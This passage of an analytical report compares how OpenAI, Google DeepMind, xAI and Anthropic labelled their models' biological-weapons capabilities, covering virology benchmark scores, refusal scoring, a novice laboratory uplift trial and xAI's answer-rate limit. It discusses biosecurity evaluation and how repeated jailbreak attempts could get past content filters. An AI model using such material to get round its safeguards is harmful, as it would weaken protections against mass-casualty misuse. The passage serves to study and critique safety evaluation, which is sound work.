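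The third step holds for anything that grows gradually, provided that the gains are in the ability the threshold describes. It is less clear that ChatGPT agent's gains were in that ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists hands-on laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and knowledge that people pick up only by doing the work, as one of the main bottlenecks for novices. ChatGPT agent's clearest advantage was in finding publications. Finding the right paper may help a novice in the laboratory, but OpenAI's tests of troubleshooting showed little or no gain.

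The fourth step is easier to defend. None of OpenAI's tests could have identified when a model crossed the High threshold. If capabilities keep rising, a company that waits for definitive evidence will probably apply the label only after a model has crossed it.

OpenAI's argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet with enough grains there is a heap. Anyone who needs a boundary has to choose one, and the cases on either side of it will be nearly alike. OpenAI's argument justifies applying the label at some point in the series of models, but it gives no reason to choose ChatGPT agent over o3 or the next model. Nor does it show that ChatGPT agent differed in kind from o3, since its premise is that the latest step was small. SecureBio's remark about qualitatively new capabilities would have better supported that claim,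 but OpenAI did not base its case on it.

In the decision model from the first section, if OpenAI put the probability of being above the threshold at 0.30 for o3 and 0.33 for ChatGPT agent (both numbers are invented), a cut-off of 0.32 would give the label to ChatGPT agent but not to o3, although the company's view of the danger had hardly changed. In cybersecurity, ChatGPT agent also performed about as well as o3, but OpenAI left it below High. The difference was that OpenAI already believed its models were closer to the threshold in biology.

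A critic who maintains a public reference on AI companies' dangerous-capability tests objected that OpenAI had never explained why it thought o3 could not give meaningful help, even though o3 had beaten 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. The critic agreed with OpenAI that ChatGPT agent might be dangerous, but thought the company had not ruled out the danger for earlier models.

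ChatGPT agent fell short of the expert consensus on both the protocol and the tacit-knowledge questions, as o3 had in OpenAI's April results, so these results can't explain why only ChatGPT agent got the High label. A better explanation is that OpenAI dealt with its uncertainty differently. It behaved like a company with a rule-in convention for o3 and a rule-out convention for ChatGPT agent, and its framework permits either.

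The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, published a more favorable assessment, Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praises OpenAI for using the High classification without definitive evidence and calls this kind of precaution essential with emerging technologies. Teran also raises open questions about how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers who want a less restricted version, and how quickly it would catch someone misusing the model.

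Teran's and the critic's views are compatible. Teran approves of acting before there is proof, and the critic's complaint implies that OpenAI could have done so three months earlier. If OpenAI was right to act on this evidence in July, the case for acting in April was nearly as good.

### GPT-5 gets the same label for a different reason

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. GPT-5 is a system of several models, and the company applied the High label to gpt-5-thinking, the slower model for harder problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats word for word the company's July sentence about lacking definitive evidence and taking a precautionary approach.

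In the rest of its explanation, OpenAI no longer argues from small gains. It writes that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of the High capability, and that it is applying the High label "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for future updates that may be more capable. This is a sensible reason to switch on safeguards, since a company that updates a model after launch will want them running before a stronger version arrives. But it concerns OpenAI's preparations and gives readers little information about what GPT-5 could do. OpenAI had earlier described both deep research and o3 as on the cusp, yet it rated deep research Medium and placed o3 below High.

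OpenAI's own tests also showed little change. ChatGPT agent with web access still had the highest score on the protocol questions, and every model remained below the median expert. o3 still scored highest on tacit knowledge. OpenAI had added TroubleshootingBench, a test built from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories but not published in that form. gpt-5-thinking came first on this test, one percentage point ahead of o3.

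The virology test changed between the two releases. In July a model had to choose a single answer, while in August OpenAI used the stricter scoring described in the first section. The two sets of percentages therefore can't be compared, but all the models beat the human baseline both times.

SecureBio's results were much the same. On the full Virology Capabilities Test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4 percent and o3 scored 42.0. On a long task on designing plasmids, small loops of DNA that virologists use, the helpful-only versions scored 0.825 and 0.830. On a test of programming a laboratory robot, gpt-5-thinking scored lower, 0.15 against 0.22. SecureBio's testers also tried manually to get dangerous help from the two models and judged them broadly similar.

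Comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3 shows more about what labels measure than comparing ChatGPT agent with o3, because ChatGPT agent had better search than o3. OpenAI judged gpt-5-thinking and o3 against the same written threshold within four months and found almost the same ability in biology, but labelled only gpt-5-thinking High. A company's labels are therefore comparable only if it keeps both its threshold and its treatment of doubt the same, and OpenAI changed its treatment of doubt between April and July.

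OpenAI does not appear to have relabelled its earlier models. In a table in the ChatGPT agent card, it still described o4-mini as "not a High capability model in biology".

### Still precautionary in 2026

More than a year later, OpenAI still called the label precautionary, although by then it had higher test scores to support it. In July 2026 it released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and decided to treat all three "precautionarily" as High. In September it used the same word for GPT-6 Astra. Both times, the company reported that scores on three of its four tests for the High label were above the indicative thresholds, the levels that make a model a candidate for the label.

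| Test | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Protocol questions | 54% | 43.5% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's score above the threshold on three of the four tests depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. Astra refused many of the tacit-knowledge questions, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the model. This is a reasonable way to set an upper bound, but without it Astra would be above the threshold on two tests. OpenAI also thinks that the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may no longer distinguish well between strong models, and it is considering retiring both.

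These later results partly test the idea that small gains add up. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has difficult virology questions, SecureBio measured 42.0 percent for o3, 53.5 percent for the strongest version of GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.8 percent for Astra. The last figure leaves out questions that the model refused, so the comparison is rough, but a rise of this size is probably real. Scores barely changed on the protocol questions, which involve correcting faulty laboratory procedures. Astra's 41.4 percent is still slightly below the median expert score that OpenAI reported in 2025, and is only a few points above it even with refusals counted as correct.

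OpenAI still calls the label a precaution for a model that passes most of its indicative thresholds, because the tests are only proxies for what a novice could do in a laboratory. It writes in both cards that further uplift studies in real laboratories may change its conclusion. The trial of 153 novices described above was a study of this kind. If later trials with newer models also found no significant difference, OpenAI could in principle remove the label even if test scores had not changed.

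The caveat is also easy to miss. OpenAI opens its assessment of Astra by saying it "determined" that the model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry, with the same wording for both. The word "precautionarily" appears only in the biology discussion that follows, so someone who reads just the opening would conclude that OpenAI had established both levels.

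OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, also have the High label in biology. SecureBio tested Astra before release, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct step change in biology.

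## Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4: two other ways to state a verdict

In August 2025 two more companies published biology results that they considered serious, but neither announced a level like ASL-3 or High. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an "alert threshold" and that the company needed more evaluation to say whether the model had gone further. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, reported that Grok 4 exceeded human experts on biology tests but posed a low risk.

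According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were by then all admitting, in effect, that their best models might have dangerous biology capabilities and that the case for releasing them therefore depended on the safeguards. The four companies stated this in such different forms that a reader could easily miss the similarity.

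### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs). Each one describes the minimum capability a model would need to open a path to severe harm if it had no safeguards. Models can improve between tests, so the company sets an alert threshold far enough below each CCL that no model should pass the CCL before the next full assessment.

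Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company responds to an alert by assessing how close the model is to the CCL and drawing up a response plan, which in most cases centres on safeguards. If it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include resetting the alert threshold. Because an alert prompts further assessment, its nearest equivalent at OpenAI is the indicative threshold, not the High label.

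Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on 1 August 2025, works on several lines of reasoning in parallel. The relevant threshold was CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model reaches it by giving someone with few resources significant help with scientific protocols, making them substantially more able to cause mass casualties than they would be without generative AI.

The term "alert threshold" suggests a test score that sets off an alarm. For Deep Think, the alert came mostly from expert judgement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports four kinds of evidence:

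- On multiple-choice tests, Deep Think beat the company's previous best model on every benchmark. Google DeepMind treats the knowledge in these tests as necessary for an attack but not sufficient, so a low score would have been reassuring and a high one settles little.
- On open-ended questions, specialists found its answers often more detailed than those of earlier models and sometimes more accurate. They did not consistently carry a user through all the key bottlenecks.
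- Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model. They estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save, and concluded that it gave substantial uplift in some parts of the process compared with web searches.
- Independent testers had only interim results at launch. They saw better planning and some actionable skill, along with errors that only an expert would notice.

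The company gives the third exercise and the model's general capabilities as the main reason for the alert. It published no figures from the experts' estimates and withheld the details of its scenarios to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't tell how far above the alert threshold the model was. The testers' remark about errors is more reassuring than it may look, because the CCL concerns people with few resources, who are the least likely to spot a mistake in a protocol.

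Google DeepMind leaves the CBRN verdict open in the card's summary table. It writes that it needs more evaluation to determine whether the model has reached the CCL, and that safeguards are in place. Later in the card, it explains that it has the safeguards because it "cannot rule out" that Deep Think has reached the level.

Those safeguards included measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers and limits on how fast anyone could use it. An automated system reviewed usage after the fact and passed suspicious exchanges to human reviewers, who could have an account disabled. Red teams tried to break the protections. Google DeepMind then wrote an internal safety case, an argument that the safeguards dealt with the risks it had found, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. The company did not have to change its security against theft, because its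 existing measures matched the level its framework required at this CCL.

### Whether an alert means the same as "High, as a precaution"

The same card contains a second alert, for cyberattacks, with a different conclusion. Like Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it builds on, Deep Think reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, which concerns cutting the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. But Google DeepMind stated outright that Deep Think had not reached the CCL itself, because it still struggled with the challenges most like real attacks. It solved 4 of the 12 hard tasks in a set covering key hacking skills, even though one success in up to 50 attempts counted as solving a task.

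An alert by itself is therefore a weaker statement than OpenAI's label for ChatGPT agent. Google DeepMind can report an alert and still believe that the model is below the level of real concern, as it did for cyberattacks. For CBRN, it added that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. This brings its verdict very close to OpenAI's decision two weeks earlier to call ChatGPT agent High without definitive evidence, and closer still to Anthropic's reason for putting Opus 4 under ASL-3. The published wording doesn't show which of the three companies thought it most likely that its model had crossed the threshold, and Google DeepMind's threshold, which refers to mass casualties, differs slightly from the other two.

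OpenAI has to classify a model as High or below High even when its capability is uncertain, while Google DeepMind can report the uncertainty as a result. If later tests showed that both companies' models had crossed their thresholds, Google DeepMind's entry would change and OpenAI's would still be "High". The drawback of Google DeepMind's approach is that "more evaluation needed" sounds milder than "High", and a reader who skims for levels reached will find none for Deep Think.

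Google DeepMind used both conventions at once. Like a rule-in company, it declined to announce that the model had reached the CCL, but it decided on safeguards as a rule-out company would. Anthropic and OpenAI tie the two decisions together, so they apply a label as soon as they judge that safeguards are needed as a precaution.

The later Gemini models received the same cyber verdict despite differences in ability. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' documents, quotes the February 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro as saying that the model, like Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had received the same verdict in 2025, although Deep Think did better on the cyber tests. The company also found 3.1 Pro more capable than 3 Pro. ConductAtlas' own summary in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* says that safeguards for CBRN remained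 active.

Google DeepMind (2025) later sharpened the definitions of its CCLs in a September revision of its framework. CBRN Uplift Level 1 now covers people with low to medium resources, and refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" instead of a mass casualty event. In April 2026, the company added a lower Tracked Capability Level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses the model against the two levels separately. A verdict on "CBRN Uplift Level 1" in that report therefore refers to a different threshold from the one applied to Deep Think, despite having the same name.

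### xAI's limit on answers

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that it had come without the system card that is standard in the industry. The company's model card and its Risk Management Framework are both dated 20 August.

The framework that xAI (2025) adopted that day has no capability levels. For misuse it sets one numerical criterion: before release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions developed with SecureBio. This measures how often the model answers, not what it can do. A model that tried to answer everything would fail even if it knew almost no virology, while refusing 97 out of 100 requests would be enough for a model better than any living virologist to pass.

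The trigger for stronger safeguards also differs. At Anthropic and OpenAI it is an ability of the model, whereas at xAI it is a user's request. xAI's framework focuses on requests with a foreseeable risk of more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI lists five steps where its models should not give detailed help, including getting around supply controls and acquiring dangerous pathogens, and it runs filters for those topics.

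xAI had earlier considered limits on test scores. In a draft from February, xAI (2025) gave examples such as 15 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test and 20 percent on BioLP-bench, which asks a model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol. The August framework kept both tests and dropped the numbers. This looks like the removal of a capability threshold, but the draft's numbers make more sense as limits on a model with its safeguards switched on. The draft calls safeguards adequate only if scores stay within the limits, and it notes that the best language models had already scored 35.4 percent on the virology test. A developer could have met the 15 percent limit by making its model refuse virology questions. Even the draft, read this way, would not have produced a label like High.

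### The Grok 4 verdict

xAI did measure what Grok 4 could do, with its safeguards removed. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives separate results for the version that developers use through an interface for software (the API) and for the version on the web.

| Test | Average human expert | Grok 4 API | Grok 4 Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 22.1% | 60% | 71% |
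| BioLP-bench | 38.4% | 47% | 44% |
| WMDP, biology questions | Not given | 87% | 88% |

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The expert average for virology comes from a test that includes images, so it isn't exactly comparable to Grok's text-only score, but the gap is large. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and wrote that Grok 4's abilities there "significantly exceed human expert baselines". It put filters for biological and chemical weapons on all its products and concluded that, with these and its other safeguards, Grok 4 "presents a low risk for malicious use and loss of control".

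xAI was blunter about test results than the other three companies. It is the only one of the four that doesn't name a level for its model, because its verdict concerns the risk that remains once the safeguards are on. xAI noted that a high score means more capability to enable weapons development but not necessarily more risk. That position is defensible, since users of the public product get only what it will answer. It is also easier to count how often a model answers than to judge whether it gives a novice "meaningful" help.

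A company with this criterion may never announce a high capability level, however good its models become. Suppose the next Grok were far better at designing pathogens. Under OpenAI's framework, that improvement could move the model up to High, and no safeguard would lower the rating. Under xAI's, the company would measure the answer rate and, if the rate exceeded 5 percent, could tighten the filters until it fell below that. Either way, the published result at release would be a pass. The criterion also doesn't cover a stolen copy of the model, which a thief could run without filters. xAI says its security is good enough to stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state, but it doesn't tie that security to the model's capability.

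It is unclear whether Grok 4 met the criterion. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August documents, points out that xAI did not say that it did, and considers the threshold close to meaningless either way. The card reports that Grok 4 answered between 0 and 1 percent of harmful requests, including under jailbreak attacks, but those requests cover crime in general, not the biology and chemistry set the framework names. The choice of set matters, since xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports answer rates of 7 and 5 percent for that model's two modes on the general set, which would miss a 1-in-20 limit if the limit applied there.

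According to the critique, xAI also does not specify whether the limit holds with or without jailbreaks. An average rate also guarantees little against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt at a restricted question had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one. This is only a rough estimate, because real attempts are not independent and a filter that blocks a topic may block every rephrasing of it.

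xAI has kept to this general approach. In a revised framework in December, xAI (2025) still organized its safety work around behaviours such as vulnerability to jailbreaks, and in June xAI (2026) put its emphasis on malicious use and ways around safeguards.

The verdicts of summer 2025 took these forms:

| Company and model | What the label names | Convention | What the company states when the evidence is unclear |
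|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | A set of safeguards, ASL-3 | Rule-out | ASL-3 applies; not determined whether the model crossed the threshold |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | A capability level, High | Closer to rule-in on paper, rule-out in this case | High, as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Position relative to a capability level | Rule-in for announcing the level, rule-out for safeguards | Alert threshold reached; more evaluation needed; safeguards in place |
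| xAI, Grok 4 | No level; the risk left after safeguards | Neither; a limit on how often the model answers | Low risk, with safeguards on |

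## Whether the 2025 models differed in measured biological capability

The four verdicts of summer 2025 can't be compared directly, but one tester can compare the models by giving them all the same questions. In biology, the closest thing to such a comparison is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). On it, the labelled models of summer 2025 did no better than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High.

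### One test, several companies' models

To build the test, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. For a human comparison, SecureBio gave virologists only questions in the specialties they had named, and they averaged 22.1 percent.

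SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and beat 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6 percent, which put it in the 81st percentile.

The table shows each model's score on the full test and its label at release. Scores with a decimal come from SecureBio's own testing. Whole-number scores come from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public table of results. They are less certain because that table cites only SecureBio's original paper, which is older than several of the models.

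| Model | Released in 2025 | Score | Biology label at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 48% | ASL-3 |
| o3 | April | 43.8% | Below High |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | 43% | ASL-3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | August | 41.4% | High, as a precaution |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 40% | ASL-3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | First half | 37.6% | No level announced |
| o4-mini | April | 37% | Below High |
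| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February | 31% | ASL-2 |

Small gaps in this table could be due to chance, because a score near 40 percent on 322 questions has a margin of error of about five points either way. o3 scored 42.0 percent when SecureBio tested it again for OpenAI's GPT-5 card. So o3, Opus 4.1, gpt-5-thinking and Sonnet 4.5 are roughly level, although o3 was the only one without a label. Among Anthropic's models, score and label do go together, since Sonnet 3.7 scored well below the three under ASL-3.

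The table omits the models whose risk designations attracted the most attention. Anthropic showed Opus 4's result only in a chart, where it scored slightly above Sonnet 3.7. SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent by hand on 25 questions and found that it did no better than o3. Without a result for Deep Think, this comparison uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model it builds on.

Grok 4 is missing because xAI tested it only on questions without images, where its two versions scored 60 and 71 percent. The nearest comparison is Justen's *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025), which covers models released up to April 2025, with ten runs of each benchmark. On the text-only questions, o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists, or about 44 percent if the experts averaged the usual 22.1. xAI ran its own test with its own settings, so the gap between Grok 4 and o3 may be partly due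 to differences in testing. Still, the highest virology score that summer may well have belonged to a model whose developer assigned it no capability level.

Opus 4 may, however, have been stronger in other areas of biology than its virology score suggests. In 2026 SecureBio tested a newer model on its Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology Capabilities Tests and found that, after correcting for refusals, only two models had done better, one of which was Opus 4. But those two models refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions, which would inflate their corrected scores if the questions they refused were the hardest.

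The strongest evidence for Opus 4's label came from Anthropic's planning trial and virus acquisition tasks, but Anthropic reported those results only for its own models. Epoch AI considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but noted that nobody could tell how o4-mini would have done in the planning trial. Epoch AI counted ten biology evaluations for Opus 4 and four for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's models might have produced equally worrying results on the same tests.

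### Why 22.1 percent and 40 percent can't share a column

Anthropic compares its models' scores on SecureBio's virology questions with a human baseline of 22.1 percent, while OpenAI uses a baseline of 40 percent. A model that scored 42 percent would have nearly twice the human score in Anthropic's comparison but only two percentage points more in OpenAI's.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 |
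|---|---|---|
| Questions | VCT questions with images | 350 unpublished troubleshooting questions with images |
| A correct answer | Every true statement and no false one | One choice from a list |
| Human comparison | Expert virologists, each in their own specialty | An "average human baseline" |

The scoring rule probably explains much of the difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's questions as sets of 4 to 10 true-or-false statements. Someone guessing on a five-statement question has a 1 in 32 chance (about 3 percent) of getting the whole set right, compared with a 20 percent chance when guessing one answer from a list of five.

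All-or-nothing scoring also exaggerates differences in skill. If every question had five statements, each judged independently, the experts' score of 22.1 percent would mean getting about 74 percent of the statements right (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), and o3's 43.8 percent would mean about 85 percent. This is only an illustration, because real questions vary in length and their statements are related, but it shows how o3 could double the experts' score without knowing twice as much virology.

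OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, scored above the human average of 40 percent on the 350 questions. TakeoverBench lists the model at 19 percent on the VCT, below the experts' 22.1 percent. Comparing the model's score from one source with the human score from the other would badly overstate or understate how well GPT-4o did relative to people.

One company's figures can't be converted into the other's, because the questions overlap to an unknown extent and OpenAI does not describe the people behind its 40 percent figure. They may have been less specialised than SecureBio's virologists, or may have answered questions in an easier format. Models can be compared fairly within OpenAI's own set as long as the scoring stays the same. In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) still showed o3 scoring highest on the 350 questions among the models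 it compared.

The VCT has also changed. The shorter version in *Beam Model Technical Report* has 107 questions without images, and the original had six fewer of these, so SecureBio must have done more than remove questions. Prompting also differed, since Anthropic showed its models ten worked examples first and Zhang and colleagues showed theirs none.

Refusals can change a score more than any of this. Suppose a model refuses half of 100 questions and gets 30 of the other 50 right. It scores 30 percent if refusals count as wrong, 60 percent if they are left out, and 80 percent if they count as correct. OpenAI counted some of GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct. A company that considers its model dangerous will usually train it to refuse more, so if refusals count as wrong, the stronger safeguards that come with a label can make the labelled model look less capable.

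In 2026 SecureBio opened a public dashboard with results for models from nine companies, all run with identical configurations. It is a much better source for comparisons than the companies' system cards.

### What a high score shows about a novice

Even a fair comparison of VCT scores would not show whether any of these models had crossed a threshold. SecureBio reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro had already beaten the median expert in February 2024, fifteen months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. If outscoring virologists on this test were enough to require a designation, the companies should have made theirs more than a year earlier.

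SecureBio also offers an explanation that makes the large gap between models and experts less alarming. The answer key for each question represents what a few virologists agreed on. Individual experts were poor at predicting this consensus, while models trained on the whole literature were good at it. That ability would help someone stuck on a laboratory problem, much as asking several colleagues would, but it doesn't mean that the model could do the experiment or that a beginner could do it with the model's help.

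In its analysis of eight developers, Epoch AI considers the VCT more informative about weapons risk than the other common tests. It compares questions from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge test that xAI used for Grok 4, to a science quiz. It also doubts the usefulness of the protocol questions that OpenAI adapted, because an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Such question-and-answer tests made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's.

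Like Google DeepMind, Epoch AI finds a low score on these tests reassuring and a high one ambiguous. Sceptics point to the need for hands-on skill, which people acquire only by practice, and for a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Epoch AI thinks sceptics may overstate the importance of hands-on skill, and notes that many people already have access to laboratories. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) is more critical, and argues that policy should not rely on or mandate assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigour. It calls for studies with clear controls and realistic conditions.

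Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could extract the models' knowledge. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written biology questions, sometimes with several companies' models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills worked on longer computer tasks, some for up to 13 hours.

Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The study's main figure, 4.16 times (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, so accuracy itself rose by a somewhat smaller factor. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, which was higher than the experts' score. Models working alone usually scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that the novices often failed to get the best answer or did not trust it.

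The exception was a long virology design task, on which people with AI scored 53 percent and people without it scored 58 percent. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so the models may have had less to add. The study is strong evidence that AI helps novices answer difficult biology questions, but participants did no laboratory work.

### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues did test novices in a laboratory, in the 153-person trial introduced in the section on Claude Opus 4. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. According to METR (2026), whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the study, the trial tested whether a novice could use AI to perform laboratory tasks they could not otherwise perform.

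Anthropic wrote in the Claude 4 system card that it was funding longer-term studies of laboratory skills and tacit knowledge. This trial fits that description and is probably one of them, but this is unconfirmed. The trial's funders were the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a member. Hong and colleagues list no grant from Anthropic itself, but they thank employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers for help with the design and operations.

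Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers assigned them at random to the internet alone or the internet plus AI, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models beforehand. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately with a pipette;
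- keeping human cells alive and growing;
- assembling two loops of DNA from fragments;
- producing a harmless virus in the cells;
- measuring the amount of a particular RNA in a sample.

Participants received a goal, a stocked laboratory and an inventory that included materials they didn't need, but no protocol. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered in advance that their main measure would be completion of the three middle tasks.

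As the earlier section reported, few people in either group succeeded, and the groups did not differ significantly. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95 percent range from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session (79.7 percent compared with 62.5 percent). The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for this task. For assembling DNA, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials,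 so although the AI group placed its first orders sooner, it was no more likely to order the right things.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and the AI group became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping. Beginners may learn much of what they need, such as what healthy cells look like, more easily from video than from text.

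### Too much caution or too little data

The trial could suggest that the labels were too cautious. Participants had Opus 4 from the start, GPT-5 from 7 August and Opus 4.1 for the last few days, all without the safety classifiers introduced because of the labels. These models beat experts on written tests, but they made no clear difference to how many novices completed the main sequence. Anthropic and OpenAI had both set their thresholds at substantial help to people with basic training, and the trial found no sign of help on that scale.

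The other reading is that the trial was too small to tell. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Nine of the 153 participants finished. Hong and colleagues estimate that, with so few successes, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only 36 percent of the time and a tripling 73 percent.

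Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much such a result should change a company's view. Suppose that before the trial a company saw a 30 percent chance that its models doubled a novice's odds of success and a 70 percent chance that they made no difference. The trial would miss a real doubling 64 percent of the time, and if there was no effect, it would find none at least 95 percent of the time. After a trial that found no effect, the company's estimate should fall from 30 percent to about 22 percent. If the company was worried about a tripling instead, the estimate should fall to about 11 percent. Using the exact counts would make both figures somewhat lower, because slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it.

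In the decision model from the first section, a company whose safeguards were a small burden applied the label whenever the probability was above 10 percent. After this trial, it would keep the label if a doubling was enough to put a model over the threshold, and might drop it if a tripling was needed. A company with a cut-off of 50 percent would never have applied the label. The trial is a reason to doubt that the mid-2025 models had crossed the threshold, but it is too weak to show that a company with a rule-out convention was wrong to apply the label.

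The results were also partly out of date when Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026, because newer models had replaced most of those they had tested. They warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst that leading AI could do. Participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, and AI might have helped with either. Future novices may also be better at using AI. But the trial spared participants some of the hardest parts of a real project, so their success rates may be higher than an attacker's would be.

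In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They therefore did not expect risk to rise in proportion to success in the laboratory. Their estimates of the risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

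Another objection is that the trial should have studied experts rather than novices. The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help to experts matters more for the most extreme risks and will come first. This may be right, and the experts who tried ChatGPT agent also thought it would help people with laboratory experience most. But this is an objection to defining thresholds around novices, and it doesn't strengthen the evidence that a model had crossed one of those thresholds.

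None of this is a reason to label Opus 4 but not o3. The laboratory trial's results cover three companies' models together. Zhang and colleagues came slightly closer to a comparison, because Opus 4 became available halfway through their study. But only 11 percent of participants used it, and the researchers found it had no significant effect on the results.

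## Claude Mythos Preview: release withheld without a capability tier

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic had strong evidence of a dangerous ability, unlike companies in several of the 2025 cases, which had applied a label without establishing that the model was dangerous. But it had no level to announce, because its policy had never included a threshold for cyberattacks. It had also just rewritten the policy so that new thresholds no longer came with safety levels.

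### Why Anthropic moved away from levels

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could introduce its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act too. When it published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the company acknowledged that this had mostly not happened. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it.

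Biology was Anthropic's example of the "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, though passing them wasn't strong evidence of high risk either. Laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

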